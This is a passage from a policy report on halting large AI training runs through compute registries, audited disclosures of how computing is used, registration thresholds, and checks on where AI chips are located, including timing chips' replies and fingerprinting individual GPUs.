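How small a cluster the inventory has to include depends on the size of the run, and the largest runs are the easiest to keep halted. Suppose officials halt the 10^26 FLOP example halfway and want it to stay halted for a year. At the efficiency assumed earlier, about 4,000 H100s could finish the remaining half within that year. They would draw less than 6 MW, so the inventory would have to include fairly ordinary data centres. If the halted run were instead ten times the size of Grok 4's, finishing the second half within a year would take about 200,000 H100s and 280 MW, which only very large sites, or several smaller ones working together, could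 provide.

Better training methods will gradually weaken this advantage. IFP cites evidence that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. After a long halt, someone might reach the same capabilities on a much smaller cluster without using the old checkpoint.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* distinguishes two ways the inventory can fail. A cluster may be secret, which is a problem of detection, or a run may be divided among several companies or countries, which is a problem of accounting because each part may look innocent until somebody adds them up. IFP considers agreements between rivals unworkable unless each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres. It wants US intelligence agencies to track foreign clusters much as they track nuclear weapons material.

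Governments could not be certain, so they would have to decide how much doubt to accept. War on the Rocks describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

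Closing data centres would make a halt much easier to verify, but everyone who relied on them would lose service. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blog post whose author disclaims expertise, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres, with inspectors and satellites to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes a less disruptive alternative in which inspectors check that the monitored machines only run permitted models, for example by repeating a sample of the work. Customers could then keep using existing models, but inspectors would still need some way to account for undeclared computing.

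The table lists what each case requires. The first three rows cover only stopping the run, and the last row covers keeping it stopped.

| Case | Steps that need a controller's name | Steps that need an address | Steps that need a complete inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known developer obeys | Finding someone who can stop the run and giving the order; the developer's name is enough | Confirming the stop, if officials want to see for themselves | None |
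| Known developer refuses or cannot act | Finding someone who can stop the run and giving the order; officials need the cloud provider or data-centre operator | Finding the machines and confirming the stop | None, if officials know every site the run uses |
| Unknown party | Finding someone who can stop the run and giving the order | Identifying the run, finding its machines and confirming the stop | Finding the machines, if officials have no lead |
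| Proof that a halted run has not resumed | Preventing resumption, by asking each controller what its cluster is doing | Preventing resumption, by inspecting clusters | Preventing resumption |

### Lifland's argument for verified disclosures

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on AI development depends on two checks. An auditor must verify that the computing it can see is used for what the company claims, and that the company has no other computing out of the auditor's sight. Otherwise, the company could label a training job as customer service or run it on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

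The argument also applies to rules that aren't about computing power. For example, if a company had to wait several months before using a new model for its own research, it could break the rule by running the model on hidden machines.

Lifland's remedy is the verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD. A company would regularly report how it divides its computing among purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and independent auditors would verify the report. Lifland would like companies to publish these reports but does not consider this essential.

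*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company might track and report its use of computing. The company would log every job on its machines. For a research job, the log would include the person responsible, the chip type, the time, the code and data, and any further jobs it started. The company would then separate the work that makes its models more capable from everything else, estimate how much computing stood idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's illustration, 64% of a company's computing goes to research that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers.

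For halting a single run, the log is more useful than the percentages. After the order, an auditor could search the log for new jobs that use the halted run's code or data. This would help identify the run and confirm that it had stopped, provided the company logs its jobs honestly.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat, but they believe extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computing power, a company with as much as Colossus 2 could hide 88,500 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for the whole example run. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take about four and a half years on that hidden hardware. The disclosures would therefore confirm the halt of an enormous run far more reliably than the halt of one just above today's legal thresholds.

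If a known developer obeys an order to halt, the run stops whether or not an auditor is watching, so the government can give an effective order without VCAD. Lifland leaves room for this. The claim excludes measures as extreme as shutting off the chips, and Lifland considers the possibility that merely delaying training runs might not require VCAD either. Lifland responds that governments should also want to slow research, because companies would otherwise keep improving their methods during the pause and make a sudden leap once training resumed. This is a reason to want VCAD for slowing AI progress in general, which is a larger aim than stopping one run.

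Lifland gives the argument only medium confidence. Larsen and Dean (2026) made a softer version of it eight days later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the blog version of their proposal. They say that limits on computing evidently need something like VCAD, and they call it "highly desirable" for other restrictions.

The better defence of Lifland's position is that a government cannot tell in advance whether a developer is obeying. A company might end the job named in the order and restart it under another name on rented machines, and only some form of verification could distinguish this from compliance. But this justifies checking the company that received the order, which is a smaller task than registering every large cluster in the country. An auditor inside the company can examine the computing it declares, but finding hidden computing requires outside evidence, such as chip sales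 and cloud providers' customer records. A registry would be one way to bring that evidence together.

### The case for doing without a registry

Few companies can train AI models at this scale, and they are well known in the field. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts this concentration among the features that make computing power suitable for verification. An official could list the likely recipients of a halt order on one page without a registry, which would take time to build and would mostly repeat what is already public about the largest sites and their users.

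Evaluators inside AI companies could also learn things that no registry would record. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* summarises a September proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for independent evaluators to work inside these companies with access much like an employee's, including to internal systems and training processes. An evaluator could identify each job and talk to the engineers running it. To deceive the evaluator, a company would have to hide a large cluster, its bills and the staff running it from someone who worked alongside its employees.

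This is convincing for a developer that obeys. It is fairly convincing for one that refuses, because the evaluator could tell officials where the run was. It does not help with an unknown party, since nobody can place evaluators in a company they haven't heard of. Evaluators could also confirm that a run has not resumed, but only at the companies that let them in. That might be enough for a run so large that only a few well-known sites could finish it.

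Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want less intrusive measures that have few downsides if the risks turn out to be small and that don't create a regulator likely to be misused. Companies would voluntarily publish how they divide their computing among tasks, similar to Lifland's disclosure proposal but without an auditor. The law would require openness only about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections, and the written principles that guide a model's behaviour.

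In the full version of the same proposals, IFP also recommends placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, inside the leading companies. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may already be enough to enforce limits within the United States without new verification technology.

Yet IFP wants a chip registry too. Chipmakers would keep track of their customers, and the Commerce Department would compile the records, mainly to keep chips away from buyers it doesn't trust. IFP also supports a bill that would require location checks to prevent smuggling. Its registry would burden chipmakers more than data centres, and no one would have to explain what their chips were doing. Its weakness for a halt is that a sales record identifies who bought the chips but not who rents them later.

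The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspections, which opponents have called a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the United States regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way, and guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. This reply is a good defence of a list of owners and addresses, but a weaker defence of inspections of what the chips are computing. War on the Rocks warns that those inspections could expose a company's most valuable methods or reveal which sites do military work.

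## What would a compute registry record, and how complete could it be?

Proposals for a compute registry describe three kinds of record, covering individual chips, clusters and training runs. A government could keep any one without the others.

| | Register of chips | Register of clusters | Register of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry contains | Serial number, chip type, present and past owners, sometimes the site | Address, total computing power, speed of the internal network, owner, operator, main tenants | Developer, purpose of the model, planned FLOP, clusters used, safety measures and planned tests |
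| Who reports | Chipmakers, sellers and buyers | The cluster's owner or the data-centre operator | The developer, with the data centre or cloud provider as a check |
| What triggers an update | Manufacture, sale, move, damage, scrapping | Construction, expansion, sale, a new main tenant, closure | A plan to train, the start, a change of cluster, the end |
| Steps of a halt it serves | Finding the machines; preventing resumption | Finding the machines; finding someone who can stop them; preventing resumption | Identifying the run; finding its machines; giving the order; confirming the stop |
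| Main weakness | Does not show who is using the chips | Does not show what the machines are computing | Omits any run whose developer stays silent |

The table combines features of published proposals with the fields that a halt would require. The register of clusters could also easily include the phone number of someone at each site who can shut the machines down.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would prioritise tracking chips over tracking data centres. Developers are learning to make many data centres work as one, secret data centres may be hard to detect, and so few companies make the chips that officials can count them where they are made. They want governments to track data centres too, but expect this to be less reliable. They focus mainly on how the United States and China could check on each other. For a halt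 inside one country, a register of clusters deserves more weight, because an official with a list of 100,000 chip serial numbers would still have to work out which data centres to call.

A register of runs could be a simple declaration before training starts or a full account of what a cluster has done. Scher and Thiergart call the fuller version compute accounting. A data centre's operator logs the work its chips do, lets inspectors check the log, and argues that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden run. Operators of larger clusters would have to account for a larger share of their hours. The example run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one H100 working for one hour. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator would have to account for about 92% of them to rule out such a run. Colossus 2 has nearly 13 billion,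 so its operator would have to account for about 99.5%.

### From a directory for inspectors to a tool of export control

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a directory of chip owners as one part of an inspection system. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the owner's training records. Inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't in the directory, so Shavit wanted an international group of governments to track every chip from the factory to its owner.

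*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) emphasized chip transfers more. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would use the ledger to find diverted chips and decide who was liable for them.

Before the 2024 election, Convergence Analysis, a policy research group, worked out a version of the registry for the United States alone. Nvidia and AMD then had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the Commerce Department could register new chips with the help of two or three companies. Tracking resales between two foreign companies would be much harder, because the United States would have to drastically expand its foreign direct product rules, which extend export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to that expansion.

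*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposed an international body, to which chip factories and suppliers would report their production volumes and sales. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, customs papers and cloud companies' purchase records, sometimes in surprise audits.

Most of the 2026 proposals are more modest, including the Institute for Progress's register of chipmakers' customers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks on exported chips that officials, exporters or private auditors could put in place within about a year.

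Both serve export controls, which limits their value for a halt. An export official wants to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country or buyer, but the chips in a domestic training run may never have left the United States, and their owner may hold them legally.

### Following a chip from factory to scrapyard

A register of chips would need a report at each of these points.

1. Manufacture. Chips already leave the factory with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, according to Asterisk. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so governments could monitor the production lines.
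2. Cutting and packaging. A factory makes many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and other plants cut the wafer up and package the chips. There are more of these plants, so Shavit wants secure transport between them. If wafers or chips go missing, the last recorded holder has to answer for them.
3. First sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders such as Dell, or through distributors. The distributors usually supply resellers. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors but describe the resellers as a diffuse network of small firms around the world.
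4. Resale. Buyer and seller should both confirm the transfer. Otherwise an owner who wanted to hide 5,000 chips could report selling them to a company that never received them.
5. Move. An owner can truck chips from one of its buildings to another without selling anything, so a ledger of sales would still show the old address. The owner would need a separate duty to report moves.
6. Scrapping. A false report of destruction would be a convenient way to get chips off the register. Shavit would have investigators look into any owner that loses or destroys a large number.

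A serial number is weak evidence that the chip is present. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that chips sit on circuit boards, which go into servers, which builders join into clusters. An inspector walking past a rack usually sees only the outermost label. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server builder Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of the missing servers, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law-firm assistant during an inspection.

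An identifier built into the chip would be harder to fake. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions one early idea, physically unclonable functions, which identify a device by tiny irregularities in its hardware. It leaves open how to add a good identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. Even a perfect identifier would not show where the chip is, so its location would have to be checked separately.

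### Finding who is behind the company name

Suppose three newly formed companies each register 15,000 H100s, and none looks important. If one developer controls all three, it has 45,000 chips and could complete the example run in about 64 days, provided it could make the chips work together.

A registry could require each company to name the people who ultimately own or control it, but someone would have to check the answers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use specialised software to search corporate filings and other public information for links between a buyer and companies under US restrictions. They rate such checks as moderately effective. The checks screen buyers before a sale but do not show what happens to a buyer afterwards, and forged documents can defeat the checks.

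Officials enforcing a halt could look beyond the filings and ask who pays for the site's electricity, who guaranteed the loan for the chips, and who holds the administrator accounts that start and stop jobs. A shell company may have its own name and address but the same payer, guarantor and administrators as its parent. If the machines are rented out, the cloud provider's customer records also matter.

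Officials only need to identify a building's operator to stop the machines in it, even if a shell company hides the owner. They do need to know who ultimately controls the machines to recognize that several small clusters belong together, or to find out where else a developer might resume a run.

Current US law leaves much of the resale market untracked. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens to chips after distributors or resellers sell them, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the chips. Nvidia and the server builders must still investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid relevant information. US export law also binds foreign resellers, but tracing chips through them may require company records that US officials cannot get without the foreign government's help.

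### Thresholds on models and thresholds on clusters

Nobody proposes to register every computer, so a registry needs a threshold above which registration is required. Existing thresholds are set either for models, by the total number of operations used in training, or for clusters, by the number of operations the machines could perform each second.

| Rule | Model threshold | Cluster threshold | Status |
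|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | None | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Rule proposed under that order in 2024 | 10^26 operations | More than 10^20 operations per second, on a network faster than 300 gigabits per second | Proposed only |

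The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses a systemic risk. SB 53 uses its threshold to decide which developers have safety and transparency duties, but neither threshold produces a list of machines.

The American cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second refers to theoretical peak speed. About 50,500 H100s would reach it at their 8-bit peak. At the useful rate assumed throughout, a cluster that size would complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 57 days. Somebody with 45,000 chips could therefore train a model above the model threshold in a little over two months without anyone having to report the cluster, although the developer would have to report the run.

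The mismatch is larger in Europe. About 10,000 H100s could pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in 29 days, with only a fifth of the computing power that the American threshold required. A government that wanted its cluster register to include every site able to do this within a month would have to set the limit five times lower. Scher and Thiergart think an international agreement might need to cover fairly small data centres, since someone could cheat by splitting a run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips. One draft treaty sets its threshold at 16 H100s.

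The 2024 proposal also dropped the wording that limited a cluster to a single data centre, so two neighbouring buildings with a fast enough link could count as one cluster. This suits modern sites, since developers such as Meta already spread one training run over several buildings.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of compute thresholds in the American proposal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes compute as a good rough guide to the risk of general-purpose frontier models but a poor one for some narrow systems. The criticism matters more to a rule for deciding which models are dangerous than to a registry of clusters, which only has to show where a large run could take place.

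### What governments already hold

The United States came close to having a register of large computing clusters. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Secretary to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The register would have covered the largest sites, though a company renting machines in someone else's building could have argued that it did not "possess" them.

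The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, handled the job. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on any large run or cluster they had or planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. It counted reinforcement learning as training. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds.

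The notices covered planned runs, so BIS would often have heard about a run before it began. But if a company decided to train suddenly, BIS could have heard only after the run was over. A company that decided on 16 April to start the 29-day run at once would have finished in mid-May, two months before its next notice was due on 15 July.

The proposed rule was also weaker on clusters than the order. It required BIS to ask about training, the ownership and protection of model parameters, safety tests and other risks. BIS could have asked for a cluster's address, but the rule did not require it to.

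The version of the rule that AGORA, a database of AI policy, collected in November 2024 was not final (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. The government presumably still has the survey answers BIS collected, but they describe the industry in early 2024, before xAI built Colossus 1.

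Export records are more recent. BIS holds the quantities and end users that companies state in licence applications and shipping declarations. These show what a buyer has received over the years but not what it has now, because US rules generally don't require foreign buyers to keep inventory logs. They also don't cover chips that stay in the United States, which a domestic halt would need to find.

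Data Center Validated End Users are an exception. These are data-centre companies abroad that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, they must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, which is the closest thing the US has to a working cluster register. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require inventory records from other buyers too. A report up to six months old may list the wrong building, but it would give investigators a recent chip count to start from.

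BIS would need more staff and better technology to run a full registry. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still not be enough.

### What the public estimates show

Epoch AI has built the best public substitute for a register of chip owners. It starts with estimates of how many chips each manufacturer has sold, then divides those chips among the main owners using company accounts, spending on equipment, analysts' reports and its own study of large data centres.

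Epoch estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. That implies a world total of around 20 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, which would be about a million. These figures exclude smuggled chips and foreign machines that Chinese companies rent.

The estimates are good enough to show who has enough computing power for a very large run, but much too coarse to reveal a hidden one. Epoch puts the computing power of Google's own chips, called TPUs, at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million gap is nearly as much as all of Colossus 2. And since Epoch works out each company's share from total sales, its figures can't be used to check those sales independently. A registry would give officials a second count, from the owners' side, to compare with the one based on sales.

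### A worked balance

The comparison works like an accountant's stock check. Take an invented country where manufacturers report selling 1,000,000 H100s. Owners have registered 940,000 of them and reported scrapping 20,000:

1,000,000 − 940,000 − 20,000 = 40,000 unexplained chips

If somebody has collected all 40,000 in one cluster, they could carry out the example run in:

10^26 ÷ (40,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 6.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 72 days.

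The registry accounts for 96% of the chips, but the other 4% could train a model above California's threshold in ten weeks. A cluster of these chips would fall below the old US reporting threshold. It could complete a run the size of Grok 4's within a year, but a run ten times that size would take almost ten years. A government can therefore rule out only runs that are too large for the unaccounted-for chips, as Shavit noted about chips that escape monitoring.

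Forty thousand entries could be missing from the registry without there being a secret cluster, because some chips will be in warehouses or on ships, some owners will have forgotten to file, and some clerks will have mistyped a number. Officials should sort the missing chips by last recorded holder. Sloppy paperwork is the likely explanation if 4,000 buyers are each missing ten chips, but officials should visit the buyers if four of them are each missing 10,000. Investigators could also look for the cluster's power use, since 40,000 working chips would draw about 56 megawatts.

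The registered chips need checking too. Suppose 10,000 of the 940,000 entries are false because the owners have secretly passed the chips on. That is 1.06% of the entries. If inspectors check n entries at random, the chance that they find at least one false one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0106)^n

The chance of finding at least one false entry reaches 95% at about 280 checks. That number depends on the share of false entries and barely on the size of the register, so spot checks are practical even for a register of a million chips. Inspectors must be able to tell a working chip from a replica. Spot checks also cannot reveal chips that were never registered, because inspectors draw their sample from the register.

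Epoch's figures imply a worldwide total of 20 million H100-equivalents. A registry that missed 4% of them would leave out 800,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in under four days. That many would be hard to gather in secret because they would draw over a gigawatt. But to reduce the gap to 40,000, the registry would have to account for 99.8% of the world's computing power.

### Where the gaps would come from

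The largest gap initially would be chips already sold. Shavit warned in 2023 that governments might be unable to locate many of the hundreds of thousands then in use, and hoped these chips would matter less as newer ones overtook them. The stock has since grown to many millions. A registry that covered only new chips would omit every chip now at the sites where the largest runs take place, so the law would have to require current owners to declare their chips.

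Much of that census would be easy, because the five American companies that own over 70% of the total already keep inventories. The rest, about 6 million H100-equivalents, belongs to many companies of all sizes. A refundable deposit might help with new chips sold to smaller owners. A buyer could pay $2,000 per chip and get it back over five years of accurate registration, so forgetting to file would cost money. But the deposit would not deter someone who had already decided to spend a billion dollars on a secret cluster.

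A registry that recorded only sales would miss the many TPUs that Google makes for its own use. Registering chips at the factory would include them.

Smuggled chips are a smaller gap, but the people who hold them are already evading the law. Epoch cites a highly uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024, and press reports of at least tens of thousands more in 2025. Epoch thinks smuggling is unlikely to bring Chinese companies level with the American giants, which would take millions of chips, but far fewer could be enough to violate a halt. If all 100,000 were H100s in one cluster, they could complete the example run in 29 days, though some are slower A100s and many are probably scattered among small buyers.

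A registry run by the United States would also miss most chips from foreign makers. Epoch reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, which may overstate real performance. American officials can monitor Nvidia and AMD by sending a few letters, but figures for Huawei's production would have to come from China's own reports or outside estimates.

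A secret chip factory is a lesser worry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares untracked chips to "ghost guns", home-made firearms without serial numbers, but concludes that almost nobody could build a near-state-of-the-art factory to make them. A known factory might under-report its output. Inspectors could check for this by fitting instruments to its machines or looking for purchases of materials that its declared output does not explain.

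### Cost, secrecy and security

Convergence Analysis expects a registry to do little harm to innovation, because registration by itself doesn't prohibit anything. The direct cost depends heavily on the kind of registry a government wants. BIS estimated that companies would spend a combined 5,000 hours or so a year complying with its 2024 reporting rule. Divided among 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person, which is a very small burden for a company spending billions on a cluster. Tracking each chip through thousands of resellers would cost far more, and much of the burden would fall on small firms not involved in large training runs.

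This favours registering clusters first and adding chips later. A cluster register would have few entries and would record where the machines are and whom to call, which is the information needed urgently in a halt. A chip register becomes worth the effort when a government has to show that no hidden cluster could resume the run.

Civil-liberties worries also depend on the registry's scope. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says the question of how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse such records should be answered before anyone sets up a registry. It suggests limiting the registry to particular chips or to large quantities. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a well-drawn limit would exempt nearly everyone. Convergence Analysis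 is more worried about how other countries would react, since worldwide transfer reports would extend American surveillance into allied countries.

Companies have better reason to worry about their trade secrets. A leaked list of planned runs would show rivals what each developer was building and how much it was spending. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls such information a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and state spies, and adds that an employee who changed jobs could take it with them. It warns that the reports could even spread knowledge of how to build more capable models, which would defeat their purpose.

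BIS would have treated the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but that would not have stopped a hacker from stealing them. Collecting less would be safer. A developer could file a cryptographic hash of its training plan, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the plan. The registry would learn nothing about the plan from the code. If officials later had grounds to investigate, the developer would hand over the plan, and they could use the code to verify that nobody had changed it since filing. Shavit uses this method for training records. It protects the details of a run, but officials would still need the developer's name and the clusters in plain text to stop the run quickly.

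An address list could also help saboteurs or a hostile army. It would add little danger for the largest sites, whose locations are already public, but more for smaller clusters and secret tenants. The agency that would issue halt orders could hold those entries itself and release one only when a halt required it.

The emergency phone numbers also need protection. An attacker who had them could impersonate an official and order a data centre to shut down. Operators would need a way to verify an order, such as calling back on a number they already had, and would have to practise it before an emergency.

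## How can the declared location of chips be checked?

A registry entry is a claim, usually made by the owner, that certain chips are at a certain address. An official could try to check it remotely by having each chip report its position as a phone does, but in 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, advised against relying on this alone. According to its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, GPS can place a device to within a few metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fake the satellite signals, which may not reach the inside of a data centre anyway. Locating chips by nearby phone masts or wifi routers is also open to manipulation and would typically require an extra antenna.

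IAPS prefers to time how long a chip takes to reply to a message. This locates the chip much less precisely than GPS does, but it relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification, also known as ping-based verification, uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. It also needs a secret key stored inside each chip. A check could go like this:

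1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the server has never used before.
2. The chip uses its secret key to produce a digital signature on the number and sends it back.
3. The server checks that the signature belongs to the registered chip. Since the number is new, nobody can have recorded the right reply in advance.
4. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
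5. It converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must lie within all of their limits at once.

The conversion in step 5 is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 km. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the figure to 100 km. The vacuum figure is safer because it holds whatever the signal passes through.

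Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives a signed reply after 6 ms:

150 km per ms × 6 ms = 900 km

The chip is within 900 km of the server, or within 600 km if the whole route is fibre. Shanghai is about 3,800 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 25 ms, so the chip is not in Shanghai. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away.

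A second landmark server can settle some of these cases. Suppose one in Penang, about 600 km north-west of Singapore, receives a reply from the same chip after 3 ms. The chip is then within 450 km of Penang, so the owner's declaration is false. The chip must be where the two circles overlap, an area that covers much of peninsular Malaysia and parts of Thailand and Indonesia.

### Late replies and fast connections

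Replies are often late because data may take an indirect route or wait in a queue, and because the chip needs time to produce its signature. The server cannot separate these delays from travel time. If the chip in Singapore took 30 ms to reply, the limit would grow to 4,500 km and the check would no longer rule out Shanghai. Deliberate delay would have the same effect, since it can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer.

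An owner gains little by delaying a chip's reply. The delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, and a commentary in the Washington Examiner in favour of location checks points out that a suspiciously large area would be noticeable. If the rules require the owner to show that a chip is outside a forbidden area, a slow reply does not meet that requirement.

The same commentary holds that attackers cannot reduce delays, while Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast connections can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Both can be right, depending on the speed a verifier assumes. At the speed of light, each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 km, which gives the 900 km circle around Singapore. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower, so a verifier might assume, say, 60 km per millisecond instead. That would shrink the circle to a more useful 360 km,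 but a chip with an exceptionally direct connection could be outside it. An official can use the smaller circle to choose which sites to inspect, but the physical limit is much better evidence for accusing a company or a foreign government.

### How precise the method is

Estimates of precision vary with the number of landmark servers and the calculation method. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. *The Chip Security Act*, in which the think tank Foundation for American Innovation argues for the bill of that name, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles (97 km) when a chip contacts a dozen or more servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a best case of about 20 miles (32 km), citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification”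 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

Errors of this size matter little for export controls, where officials usually need to know only which country a chip is in. They matter more for a halt, because officials enforcing an order need to know which building to enter. The method could show that a cluster had moved from Virginia to Texas, but it might not distinguish two data centres in the same county. Officials would have to get the address from the registry and use the timing to check that it was roughly right.

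A landmark server in or near the declared building would help considerably. A reply within 0.1 ms would put the chip within 15 km of the server. But the chip would have to produce its signature very quickly, since each millisecond this takes adds 150 km to that distance limit.

### When no reply comes

A chip can reply only if it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore cannot track chips while they are being shipped or stored. A working cluster on an isolated network cannot reply either, and its owner may have isolated it for good security reasons.

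A chip may stop replying because it has failed, so silence alone does not prove that anybody has moved it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year, or more than one a day. One silent chip is no cause for alarm, but if 10,000 stopped replying in the same week, that would be a good reason to send an inspector. A registry could require every chip to reply at least once a month and make the owner explain any that did not.

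A halt can create this problem on a large scale. If officials cut the power to a site, every chip there stops responding to location checks, just when they want to be sure that nobody is removing the machines to resume the run elsewhere. They would need guards, seals or frequent visits, or they could leave enough power to switch on a few cabinets at a time for checking. If the developer instead ends its job and leaves the machines on, the location checks keep working, but someone could start a new training run. Detecting that run would require evidence of what the chips are doing, which location checks do not provide.

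### Making sure the right chip replied

The timing limits only how far away the signing key can be, so if somebody steals a chip's key, another device could produce the signature while the chip works elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design its protections for these keys to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chips. Such an attack would require specialist laboratory equipment, and since each chip has its own key, a smuggler hiding 40,000 chips would presumably have to repeat it 40,000 times. Stolen keys are therefore more of a concern when the suspect is a government than when it is a small reseller.

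Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by tiny irregularities in its hardware instead. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a fingerprint of that GPU. The program takes a starting number, called a seed, and each seed produces a different fingerprint. Somebody would record many fingerprints of each chip before its sale. The verifier would later ask for the fingerprint from a seed not yet used in a check, so a recording of an old reply would not pass.

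They tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud provider and ran each of two seeds ten times on every GPU, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the register and the other two as the check. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, although the sample was small and the true figure could be as low as 98.5%.

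This is encouraging, but 24 GPUs is a small sample. If 1.2% of single runs also gave the wrong chip in a cluster of 100,000, each round of checks would misidentify about 1,200 chips. The error rate could well be higher, because more chips means more near matches, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints of each chip. They have not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, or whether someone could use a computer to imitate a chip.

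Timing is another difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light to travel to the Moon and back. The verifier would have to subtract the expected running time, and a small error would ruin the result:

1% of 2.9 seconds = 29 ms, which corresponds to 29 × 150 = 4,350 km

This is more than the distance from Singapore to Shanghai. The experiment measured how well fingerprints identify chips and did not try to locate any. Until there is a much faster version, or one with very regular timing, fingerprints may be most useful to inspectors already in the building, who don't need timing to locate the chips.

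### From a prototype to Nvidia's software

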